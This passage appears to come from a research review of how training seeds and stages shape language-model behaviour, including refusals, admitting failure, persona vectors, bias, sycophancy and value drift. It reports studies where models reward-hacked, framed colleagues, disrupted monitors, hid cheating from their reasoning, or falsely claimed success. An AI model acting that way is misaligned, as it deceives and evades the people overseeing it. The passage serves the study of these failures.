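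The word "seed" can therefore mislead, because on ordinary parallel hardware a pretraining seed doesn't determine which requests the finished model will refuse. A developer who lost a checkpoint probably couldn't recover its refusal profile by pretraining again from the published seed. A researcher measuring variation between runs can repeat the same seed and still see most of the variation that a new seed would produce.

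### Other safety data and an imperfect judge

The main comparison keeps post-training fixed. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples used in SFT with the same number from other public collections. With the new examples, same-base pairs still agreed more than same-recipe pairs, by 0.178. But the correlation between models with the same base and different safety examples was only 0.558, far below the 0.811 for models with different pretraining runs and the same safety examples.

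Changing the safety examples had a much larger effect on which requests the models refused than repeating the pretraining did. It also roughly halved how often they failed to refuse, from 49 to 25 percent by the judge's labels. Nearly all the extra disagreement between models over what to refuse came from requests of a type that the original safety examples had covered directly. A developer who revises the safety data should therefore expect changes in which requests the model refuses, even if the base model stays the same.

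The judge labeled too many answers as non-refusals. In an audit of 383 answers, people agreed with only 53 percent of its non-refusal labels, although it identified 98 percent of the real non-refusals. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate of the models' average non-refusal rate from 52.8 percent to 27.8 percent.

Such errors could also exaggerate the agreement within same-base pairs. Two models with the same base often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may mislabel both in the same way. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labeled them. With three answers per request and no correction for noise, their labels gave a mean correlation of 0.635 for same-base pairs and 0.479 for same-recipe pairs, a difference of 0.156 (95 percent interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's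 labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers, so the judge may have enlarged the difference but did not create it.

### Fine-tuning seeds in larger models

Evidence from models larger than 1 billion parameters comes from studies that fine-tune one released model several times, changing only the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers that contained no questions about safety. They trained five versions for each combination of model and data and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

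Fine-tuning on either collection made both models more harmful, but the amount depended on the seed. The largest gap came after four passes through Dolly, when the Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of this gap is sampling noise, because the models' answers to the same request varied. For a score near 0.78, based on one answer to each of 440 requests, the standard error from sampling is at most $\sqrt{0.78\times0.22/440}\approx0.02$. Sampling alone would not usually produce a gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest of five runs, but one such gap is less surprising among many combinations of model, data and training length. Fraser and colleagues also found some variation between seeds with greedy decoding, which removes most of the sampling noise.

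They got a different result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface. The fine-tuned models were less harmful on average than the original, probably because OpenAI applies its own safety measures, but scores still varied widely across five seeds. Whether fine-tuning raised or lowered average harmfulness therefore depended on the model and the fine-tuning service, but scores varied between seeds in both cases.

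*Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests ways to control what a model refuses, compared two seeds for each of three recipes on Qwen3-8B. At matching points in training, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of needless refusals differed by as much as 8 points on one test. Changing the training data had much larger effects.

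These gaps are broadly compatible with the results at 1 billion parameters. If the average refusal rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 points across post-training seeds, two seeds will typically differ by about 3 points, and the largest gap among many pairs will be wider. But neither study reports how often two models agreed on individual requests, so their results can't show whether larger models post-trained from the same base agree as closely as those of Chang and colleagues.

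Neither study varied the pretraining run, but Chang and colleagues found that the gap between same-base and same-recipe pairs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This is weak evidence of a downward trend. The smallest models refused so few requests that their rates had less room to vary, which lowers correlations. All the models also came from *DataDecide* and went through nearly the same post-training procedure, without RL.

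Testing a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way would take far more computing time. Each of Madaan and colleagues' ten pretraining runs took about 15,000 hours of A100 processor time, whereas post-training and testing one of the 1-billion-parameter models took about 32 hours on the newer H200. Madaan and colleagues did not release their models, so another group would probably have to repeat the pretraining.

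## Admitting failure and other behavior across repeated post-training

Chang and colleagues trained their chatbots with SFT and DPO but not reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model trains on its own outputs, so a chance behavior early in training can reinforce itself. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an RL stage up to 20 times from the same starting model. The resulting models were about equally good at the task but differed greatly in how often they admitted that an attempt had failed.

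### Twenty runs on an arithmetic task

In the main task, Countdown, the model gets four numbers and a target, and must use each number exactly once in an expression that equals the target. For example, it could reach 49 from 1, 4, 5 and 6 with (4 + 6) × 5 − 1. A program can check every answer, so it is always clear whether the model failed.

Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on 1,000 examples, of which 865 showed correct solutions and 135 showed how to admit failure. Each of the 135 began with a model's real attempts at a problem with an unreachable target, cut off after at least eight tries. It then ended with a short, accurate statement that the search had failed. All 20 runs started from this fine-tuned model.

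The RL stage lasted 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of four problems. Correct answers earned a reward and wrong answers earned none, so a wrong answer that admitted failure earned the same as one that falsely claimed success. The algorithm, a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and makes better-than-average answers more likely. The seed set the order of the problems and the random sampling of the answers.

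The *disclosure rate* is the share of a model's finished but wrong answers that admit the failure. If a model gets 280 of 480 answers wrong and admits it in 182 of them, its disclosure rate is 0.65. A program identified admissions by searching for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest". Each run gave 24 sampled answers to each of 20 test problems, which Feng and colleagues had chosen because the starting model failed on them and admitted it.

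After training, the solve rate (the share of answers that were correct) ranged from 0.340 to 0.490 across the 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.047. The disclosure rate varied more widely, from 0.257 to 0.903, with a standard deviation of 0.185. Sampling noise explains little of this spread, because with about 280 wrong answers per run, the standard error of each run's disclosure rate is at most about 0.03. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a developer couldn't have used the solve rate to find the runs with high disclosure rates.

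On average, RL hardly changed the disclosure rate, which went from 0.677 to a mean of 0.628. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. A researcher who trained only once could have concluded that rewarding correct answers makes a model either much more or much less open about its failures.

Answers that didn't admit a failure either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. In one, the model was trying to reach 10. It worked out that 18 − 5 − 3 = 10, wrote "Yes!", and then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15 and uses the 5 twice. False claims of success made up 9 to 28 percent of the failures, depending on the run.

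The choice of test problems doesn't seem to have created the spread. On 80 other problems that had played no part in the selection, disclosure still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88. The wording of the admissions matters more, because the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113 when Feng and colleagues counted a much broader set of phrases as admissions. The low rates in some runs were therefore partly due to a change in how those runs admitted failure, but the remaining spread is more than twice that of the solve rate.

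### Other tasks and larger models

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, a second task (finding the shortest path through a small grid) and another RL algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure range | SD of disclosure | Solve range | SD of solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.185 | 0.340–0.490 | 0.047 |
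| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, different SFT | 20 | 0.171–0.895 | 0.220 | 0.530–0.740 | 0.063 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.255 | 0.375–0.492 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.349 | 0.460–0.610 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.281 | 0.150–0.561 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, no SFT | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.238 | 0.302–0.619 | 0.106 |
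| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.047 | 0.227–0.263 | 0.013 |

The contrast is clearest in OLMo-2-1B, where disclosure varied 7.5 times as much as the solve rate. At 7 billion parameters, disclosure varied only 2.3 times as much, because the solve rate also varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.56. The disclosure rates of those runs are also less comparable, because they are based on different sets of failed answers, and a run that solves more problems is probably left with harder ones.

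The 32-billion-parameter experiment has the same weakness and only eight runs. Its method also differed, because Feng and colleagues asked for admissions in the prompt instead of teaching the model to admit failure through SFT. The program missed many of the model's admissions, and estimates based on reading the answers ranged from 0.173 to 1.000. So disclosure still varies between runs of larger models, but these experiments don't show that it varies while ability stays the same.

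Some models did not show a large spread in disclosure. In three runs of a version of Qwen-1.5B trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, disclosure differed little. In three runs of Microsoft's Phi-4, disclosure was high every time, while the solve rate varied substantially. With only three runs, a wide spread is easy to miss, but these cases suggest that the size of the spread depends on the model.

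The spread may also depend on when training stops. Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs to step 600, and their disclosure rates fell to 0.039, 0 and 0. Part of the spread at step 300 could therefore come from disclosure declining faster in some runs than in others. But five 7-billion-parameter runs still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600.

### How rounding and sampling can redirect a run

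Feng and colleagues tested how small a difference could change the outcome. They fixed the seed and the order of the problems, and varied only whether the computer processed the 32 answers in each training step all at once or in smaller groups, adding up the gradients at the end. This choice affects only the rounding.

| Answers processed at a time | Disclosure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
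| 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

The standard deviation of these six disclosure rates is about 0.25, so rounding alone produced at least as much variation as changing the seed did. When Feng and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed, grouping and type of processor, they got identical results all five times. Training on a single processor can therefore be repeatable, unlike Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns. But an exact repeat doesn't show how much the recipe's results vary, and moving the run to another type of Nvidia processor changed its disclosure rate from 0.787 to 0.204.

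Runs can also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the weights and the optimizer's memory of earlier updates. They continued the run from that state to step 300 ten times, with the same problems in the same order, changing only the random choices the model made while writing answers. The ten continuations ended with disclosure rates from 0.11 to 0.88, so the first half of training had not determined whether this model would usually admit its failures.

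That was the widest of eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral sentence instead of an admission. The median standard deviation across the eight was 0.10, about half the spread among full runs. When Feng and colleagues branched the same run at step 240, the continuations ended between 0.18 and 0.53. Continuations of another run, branched at step 150, ranged only from 0.56 to 0.91. How much the result can still vary after a given step therefore depends on the run.

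In another experiment, Feng and colleagues looked for the point in an answer where the runs differ. In most answers, the model reached a point where it had stopped searching and could have reported failure, but what it did next varied. The researchers cut answers off after the last attempt and inserted the paragraph break that had come before admissions in the SFT examples. Admissions became more common, and the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not reduce the spread further. Supplying the first two words of an admission raised the rate by another 14 percentage points.

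In this format, the runs seem to differ mainly in how readily they start to admit a mistake. This doesn't show whether a model that stays silent about a mistake has detected it, because being told about an error may not have the same effect as noticing it.

### Why loosely constrained behavior varies most

This instability also affects behavior unrelated to admitting failure. Feng and colleagues put the sentence "Thanks for the question." at the start of half the SFT examples, chosen without regard to whether the answer was right. The fine-tuned model began 49 percent of its answers with that sentence. The RL reward did not depend on the sentence, yet after 300 steps its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across 20 runs.

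They then made the sentence depend on a marker. Every prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the SFT examples included the sentence after every A and never after B. The RL reward again ignored the sentence. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300, with the last one at 99.3 percent. Use of the sentence went from highly variable to almost perfectly repeatable once the examples determined when to include it.

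A simplified calculation shows why a rule could have this effect. Suppose the sentence appears with probability $p$, and that a single number $\theta$, the log-odds of $p$, controls it. Let $x_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ contains the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and let $A_i$ be the answer's reward minus the average for its group. An RL step then changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i A_i\,(x_i-p).$$

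Suppose that $p=0.5$ and that four of eight answers contain the sentence. By luck, three of those four are correct, but only one of the other four is. The average reward is 0.5, so $A_i$ is 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. The sum is 1, and the sentence becomes more common although it didn't help make the answers correct. But if the sentence appears in every answer and $p$ is close to 1, each $x_i-p$ is close to zero, so luck has almost no effect on how common the sentence becomes.

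When the sentence is unrelated to success, these random changes in $\theta$ have a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the typical change in $p$ is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which is more than 100 times larger at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.99$. So $p$ drifts very little under a rule that pushes it close to 1 after one marker and close to 0 after the other.

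Feng and colleagues conclude that a behavior varies most between runs when training only loosely constrains when it should occur. Chang and colleagues' refusal results fit this conclusion. Their SFT data trained refusal directly, and changing the post-training seed barely altered which requests a model refused.

The explanation isn't yet precise enough to predict how much a given behavior will vary. In each of four further experiments, the SFT examples tied a fixed sentence to failure. Two of the sentences were admissions, and the other two were "Roses are red, violets are blue." and "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf." The standard deviations across 20 runs were 0.141 and 0.229 for the admissions, 0.172 for the roses sentence and 0.088 for the kettle sentence. All four sentences had the same role, so something other than the strictness of the rule must also affect the variation.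 The explanation would also be circular if researchers called a behavior loosely constrained only after seeing it vary. The marker experiment avoids this problem because Feng and colleagues fixed the rule before training.

Feng and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a side effect of GRPO pushes runs apart. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, GRPO makes every part of the wrong ones less likely, including any admission of failure. The spread did not shrink detectably when they removed this effect in 20 runs, and the solve rate fell by about 6 points.

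### Keeping failed answers close to the starting model

If disclosure drifts because the reward ignores it, a developer could try to limit the drift. Feng and colleagues added a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. For each token in a wrong but properly formatted answer, the penalty is proportional to

$$e^{r}-r-1,\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi_{\text{now}}},$$

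where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give the token. The expression is zero when the probabilities are equal. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.25, then $r=\ln 2$ and the expression is about 0.31. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model can still change freely where it succeeds.

With the penalty, the standard deviation of disclosure across 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.189 (measured by retesting the original runs) to 0.089. The average disclosure rate stayed about the same, but the solve rate fell by 6 points. On the shortest-path task, the spread fell to about 30 percent of its former size and the solve rate fell by about 8 points.

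Some of this narrowing happened because the penalty slowed learning, and runs differ less early in training. The penalized runs at step 300 had about the same solve rate as the original runs at step 150, when the original runs' standard deviation of disclosure was 0.139. The penalty therefore narrowed the spread by a further third that slower progress doesn't explain, although this comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

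The loss of accuracy may be hard to avoid. Penalizing only the end of an answer, where the admission would appear, did not detectably reduce the spread. Penalizing only the failed reasoning before it reduced the spread about as much as penalizing the whole answer, and lowered accuracy about as much. The reasoning is also the part that has to change for the model to get better at the task.

The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such trade-off. Across 19 pairs of runs, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 0.281 to 0.090 and raised the solve rate by 7 points. It also raised average disclosure from 0.32 to 0.80, because it preserved a habit that most of the unpenalized runs had partly lost. By a broader measure, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 percent of failures, and wrong answers that ended without comment fell from 21 to 2 percent. These results come from one model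 on one task, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to others.

The timing of the penalty matters too. Feng and colleagues took ten saved states from penalized runs and continued each one four times with the penalty and four times without it. Keeping the penalty reduced the standard deviation among continuations from 0.138 to 0.065. They could not establish any reduction when they introduced the penalty only in the second half of a run.

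A penalty of this kind preserves whatever the starting model does, good or bad, so it helps only if SFT has already produced the desired behavior. A developer could instead reward the behavior directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, for example, describes training models to report their own misconduct. Rewarding a behavior requires the developer to know in advance which behavior to protect and how to score it. The reward can also come too late. In coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions of failure had no effect once the model had stopped producing them, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model still gives.

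### Misalignment after learning to cheat

When training directly rewards a behavior, that behavior can reappear in run after run while its side effects vary. *Reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, may be an example. On a coding task, the model might make the program exit before the tests can fail. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to do this during RL also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families.

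The researchers taught the models about three ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by fine-tuning the models on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned them. They then trained the models with RL in coding environments where the cheats worked. Most models learned to cheat reliably, but the resulting misalignment was not consistently high across runs. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for three pairs of runs, with the runs in each pair differing only in seed.

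| Model and source of knowledge | Seed | Average over all tests (%) | Framing a colleague (%) | Disrupting a monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, documents | 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, documents | 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 3 32B, documents | 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 3 32B, documents | 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |
| Olmo 3 7B, documents and prompt | 1 | 10.1 | 44 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, documents and prompt | 2 | 14.8 | 71 | 3 |

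The two runs in each pair have fairly similar averages, but their results on individual tests can be far apart. In the first two pairs, one run framed a colleague more often and the other disrupted the monitor more often, so the differences partly canceled in the average. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points unless each test used only a few dozen answers.

Two seeds per model are too few to estimate how much such runs vary, and much of the inconsistency Golechha and colleagues describe is between models and between tests. For example, when they taught models the cheats both ways at once, average misalignment rose in three of the four models but fell in the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. They also chose most of the checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked, so the choice of checkpoint could explain some of the difference between two seeds. The replication is good evidence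 that reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that chance determines when it does.

In a follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom report a possible drawback of penalties that keep a model close to its starting point. Of two runs that learned to cheat, the one with such a penalty hid the cheating from its written reasoning, and the one without it did not. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

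### An effect that changed sign

Researchers who compare two RL recipes often train each one once and test the difference across many questions. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how this can go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation, reason in writing, and then decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They wanted to know how much the decision depends on the content of the reasoning.

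To measure this, they either cut the second half of the reasoning or replaced the reasoning with neutral filler. If the content matters, cutting half of it should change fewer decisions than replacing it with filler. Before RL, cutting changed 27.7 percent of decisions and filler changed 40.3 percent, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

Mendi and Bent then trained the model three times with a reward for correct decisions only. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The negative gap means that in the second run, keeping half the real reasoning changed more decisions than the filler did. Each gap was statistically significant when they tested it across individual conversations, so with only one run they could have reported a significant result in either direction.

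A second recipe, which also rewarded the model for depending on its reasoning, gave gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Its average gap was higher than the first recipe's, at 0.084 compared with 0.029, but the difference has a standard error of about 0.054 across runs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the extra reward worked. Comparing only the second run of each recipe would have shown an apparent improvement of 0.18.

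### When repeated RL runs agree

Success at the rewarded task can be very consistent across runs of the same recipe. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects with diagnostic tools. Three RL runs rewarded only the final result, and the resulting models succeeded in 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent of attempts at the main test tasks. Three other runs also rewarded useful intermediate steps, and their models succeeded in 69.2, 68.0 and 68.8 percent. The standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so comparing just one run of each recipe would have shown the second recipe's advantage of roughly 20 points.

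These spreads are too small to be evidence of real differences between the runs. Each score comes from 250 attempts, and if every attempt had the same chance of success, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points. The observed spread may be smaller because some tasks almost always succeed and others almost always fail, or because the three runs happened to get similar scores.

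*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code. The standard deviation of accuracy across three seeds was below 0.5 percentage points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. The reasons for failure were also fairly repeatable. With one method of selecting the tests used for the reward, 17.3 percent of the larger model's programs exceeded their time or memory limits (standard deviation 1.3 points), compared with 8.7 percent (standard deviation 0.9 points) with another. The choice of tests directly affects whether a slow program earns a reward, so training constrains this behavior much more tightly than it constrains the admissions in Countdown.

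Accuracy can vary more than other behavior across training seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied widely, but the models from all three seeds reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. However, the share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 percent.

Most of these experiments repeat only the last stage of training. Yu and colleagues' three seeds start from the same SFT checkpoint, as do the runs within each of Feng and colleagues' sets. The spread in their results therefore excludes any variation that repeating SFT or pretraining would add.

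## When traits appear and change within one run

Testing a run's checkpoints in order shows when a trait appears and how later training changes it. How strongly the model's behavior shows the trait can change separately from the trait's internal representation, a pattern in the model's activity that accompanies the trait and can help produce it. For example, an assistant may almost never write anything cruel and still have a representation of cruelty, since predicting a villain's next line in a novel would be hard without one.

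### Persona vectors in Olmo 3

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from early pretraining to mid-training. A *persona vector* is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. The four traits they chose were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

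To compute one, they gave the model a description of a character called Alex and the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet full of cash. In half the prompts Alex was malicious, and in the other half he was kind. The model continued the text, and a second model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only continuations that passed 50 on both. They averaged the model's activity at one layer over the words it had generated, then subtracted one average from the other:

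$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{evil}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{kind}}$$

To test the vector, they added it to the activity $\mathbf{h}$ at the same layer while the model continued neutral prompts:

$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activity, so $c=0.5$ adds a vector half that long. If the trait score rises, the direction can steer the model.

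The first usable vectors came from a checkpoint 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. The directions may have formed even earlier, because checkpoints before that one could not write coherent text in character. Humor developed much more slowly and could barely be steered even at the end. As controls, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried random directions and vectors computed from the same texts with shuffled labels. Neither had much effect, and the real vectors changed the scores three to ten times as much.

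A checkpoint's steering vector for a trait could work well even if the checkpoint rarely expressed that trait when prompted. Some checkpoints seldom produced a passable continuation, yet their vectors steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. Vectors from early pretraining also worked on the finished assistant, after SFT, DPO and RL, although later vectors generally worked better. Post-training weakened steering, mostly at the DPO stage, but did not eliminate it.

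The directions changed over time. The cosine of the angle between the earliest usable vector and the final one was about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding the early vector with $c=0.5$ therefore moves the activity along the final direction as much as adding the final vector with $c=0.15$ would, and most of the change is in other directions. This may be why the early vectors still work but less well.

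The trait itself may have changed little even when the cosine is 0.3. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from a single checkpoint using descriptions, dialogues and stories, the cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet all three could steer the model. Evidently, many different directions produce evil text. The extraction method was the same at every checkpoint, but each vector depends on the text that checkpoint wrote, and that text changed. For example, sadism became more common in the evil continuations during early training.

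They repeated the analysis on Apertus 8B, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. Usable vectors already existed at that checkpoint. Most also worked on the finished assistant, but evil vectors taken from checkpoints before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it. The directions therefore appeared early under a second recipe too, but they survived post-training less consistently.

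### Social bias from stage to stage

Social bias also appears early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* measured it with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where a bias score of 50 percent means no overall preference for stereotyped sentences. In OLMo 2 1B, the scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 7 percent of pretraining. In a separate early run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46 percent at the start to 58 percent by step 20,000. Bias changed little overall during mid-training, SFT, DPO and RL.

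The timing suggests that the model learns stereotypes along with other word statistics. To test this, the researchers counted how often the words in each stereotype appeared within 40 words of each other in samples of the training text. These counts did not predict which sentence a model would prefer at the start of training, but they did from step 2,000 onward in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. The correlation is consistent with learning from co-occurrence, but the timing alone is weak evidence because most abilities improve during the same period.

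To see whether post-training replaces the representation of a stereotype, the project compared the base and post-trained versions of three models. It disrupted the words that name a group, which removed the model's usual preference, then restored the original activity at one position and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training had kept the representation and slightly changed its effect, in no consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and fell by 9 percent in Llama 3.2.

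A test that required OLMo 2 to answer multiple-choice questions would have made its bias appear to start later than it did. Early checkpoints strongly favored particular answer letters regardless of the question. Because stereotyped answers were spread evenly across the letters, the measured bias was close to zero even at checkpoints that preferred stereotyped sentences.

### Sycophancy from stage to stage

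Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference optimization, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for sycophancy at each released stage of training. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it picks the user's stated view from two choices, so 50 percent is neutral. The advice test combines several measures of flattering the user or avoiding unwelcome advice.

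| Test | Model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference optimization (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
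| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause, since every SFT model already had at least 92 percent of the score that followed preference optimization. Such ratios make later changes look small on the opinion test, because even a neutral model would score 50. Olmo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above at the end. Its largest rise, 11.7 points, came in the final RL stage. Ai2 released one run of that stage, and Feng and colleagues found that RL can greatly change a loosely constrained behavior by chance, so another run might not show the same jump.

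The timeline also depends on the test. In all three families, the base model gave up correct answers more often than the SFT model did on the rebuttal test, but scored lower for sycophancy on the opinion and advice tests. A researcher who ran only the rebuttal test would have concluded that SFT reduces sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also found a sycophancy direction in each finished model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In two of the three families, SFT and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. Human preferences could still be responsible, because a good part of the SFT data came from other models that had gone through preference training.

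The two studies of Olmo 3 measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that DPO weakened steering toward sycophancy, measured as the increase over the model's ordinary level. The table gives that ordinary level, which rose slightly on all three tests. Steering has less room to increase sycophancy in a model that already agrees with the user more often, although the two studies also used different prompts.

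### How quickly fine-tuning changes a model's stance

The released stages cover only a few points in post-training. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved checkpoints throughout SFT and preference optimization of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these estimates over each topic's questions and answers to get $v_t(s)$, the probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$.

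*Drift magnitude* is the change in that probability between the start $t$ and end $t'$ of a training stage:

$$M_s=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value:

$$\eta_s=\frac{\text{steps to reach that interval}}{\text{total steps in the stage}}$$

Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points (a magnitude of 0.38). Nearly all of the rise took place in the first 9 percent of supervised fine-tuning (a drift time of 0.09).

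Both measures can mislead. Magnitude compares only the start and end of a stage, so it misses a rise followed by a fall. A low drift time can mean rapid change or hardly any change, because a flat curve is close to its extreme value from the start.

The SFT data largely determined the direction of the drift. The same base model became 15 points more supportive of immigration and only 1 point more neutral when trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. This matches the training data, in which Bhatia and colleagues classified 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Many of the neutral WildChat answers were GPT-3.5 refusals, which the new models learned to copy.

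Preference optimization on two standard datasets changed stances less, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, which understates some of their results. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with the RL method PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a variant of preference optimization that doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

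They then built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained models to prefer either the supportive or the opposing answers. The table shows how much the probability of the favored stance rose in Llama 3 3B, after SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Learning rate | Abortion, trained to support | Abortion, trained to oppose | Immigration, trained to support | Immigration, trained to oppose |
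|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0000005 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

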